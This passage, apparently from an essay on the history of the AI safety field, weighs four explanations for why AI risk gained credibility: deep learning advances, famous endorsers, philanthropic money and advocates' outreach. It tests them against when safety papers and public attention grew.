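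Transformer also has an interest here, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. The article discloses the connection and still criticises people close to the funder, which makes it more believable.

### Four explanations for the rise

Deep learning, famous endorsers, philanthropy and the advocates' own outreach could each explain why AI risk gained credibility. Under each explanation, this should have happened at a different time.

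| Explanation | When credibility should rise | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in deep learning | Soon after each visible advance, even among people the advocates never met | Growth from 2015, and again after ChatGPT | The 2009 textbook; the flat share of ethics papers |
| Famous endorsers | Within months of an endorsement | Press attention in 2014 and 2015 | Few reviewed safety papers as late as 2020 |
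| Philanthropic money | A year or more after large grants, with a fall if they stop | Growth after FLI's grants in 2015 | Continued growth after the FTX fund collapsed |
| Outreach | First among the people contacted, then slowly as recruits build careers | Chalmers, Price and Tallinn | The sudden jump in 2024 |

Most of these causes were present together at the two times when credibility rose fastest. The first was in 2014 and early 2015, when the famous endorsements, the open letter and Musk's donation to FLI came within a year, while neural networks were improving rapidly. Pueyo also points to a special issue of *Science* from that period, with an interview in which Russell warned about superintelligence. The second began in 2022, when the Future Fund's money, ChatGPT and Hinton's departure from Google came within about eighteen months. Ahmed herself told Overthink that ChatGPT alarmed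 people who had been sceptical, and that the ideas would not have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy.

The periods when only some of the causes were present are more informative. Before 2012 there was little deep learning to worry about, hardly any money, and no endorser as famous as Hawking. Yet Russell and Norvig discussed Friendly AI in 2009, and Chalmers took up the singularity after he was invited to the Summit. Only the advocates' ideas and contacts explain these cases well, but there are few such cases.

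The endorsements and Musk's money were in place from 2015 to 2021, yet Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers in 2020. Endorsers could make a subject acceptable to discuss without making it a large area of research. The collapse of FTX then removed a major source of money, but the number of papers multiplied. Because other funders remained, this shows only that the field did not depend on FTX, not that money was unimportant.

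Deep learning is the best explanation for the jump in 2024. Many of the new papers are about attacking or training language models, and researchers could not have written them before such models existed. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson described people turning to AI safety for answers after language models spread rapidly. But better AI alone does not explain why safety's share grew while ethics' share stayed level, since better models can also discriminate and invade privacy on a larger scale. Companies' need for models that behave predictably may explain some of the difference, and so may the advocates' earlier work, which had produced a vocabulary and a list of research problems by the time the models arrived.

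A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the advocates had brought the idea of dangerous machines into the mainstream. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, and the commenter thought that recent progress in AI might have led the Pope and the United Nations to speak about it anyway. The films may explain why the public grasped the idea so quickly once AI systems could hold a conversation, but they cannot explain the timing, since people had been watching them for decades while academics ignored the subject.

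The effects of outreach are harder to date than those of the other three, because they could take ten years to appear. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter story with their decision to join the field. A student who read them in 2010 might have published a first safety paper in 2016 and led a team by 2023, so the effects of early outreach would appear in the same years as those of deep learning. Outreach also helped bring about some of the endorsements and the money, through Tallinn and, less directly, Musk.
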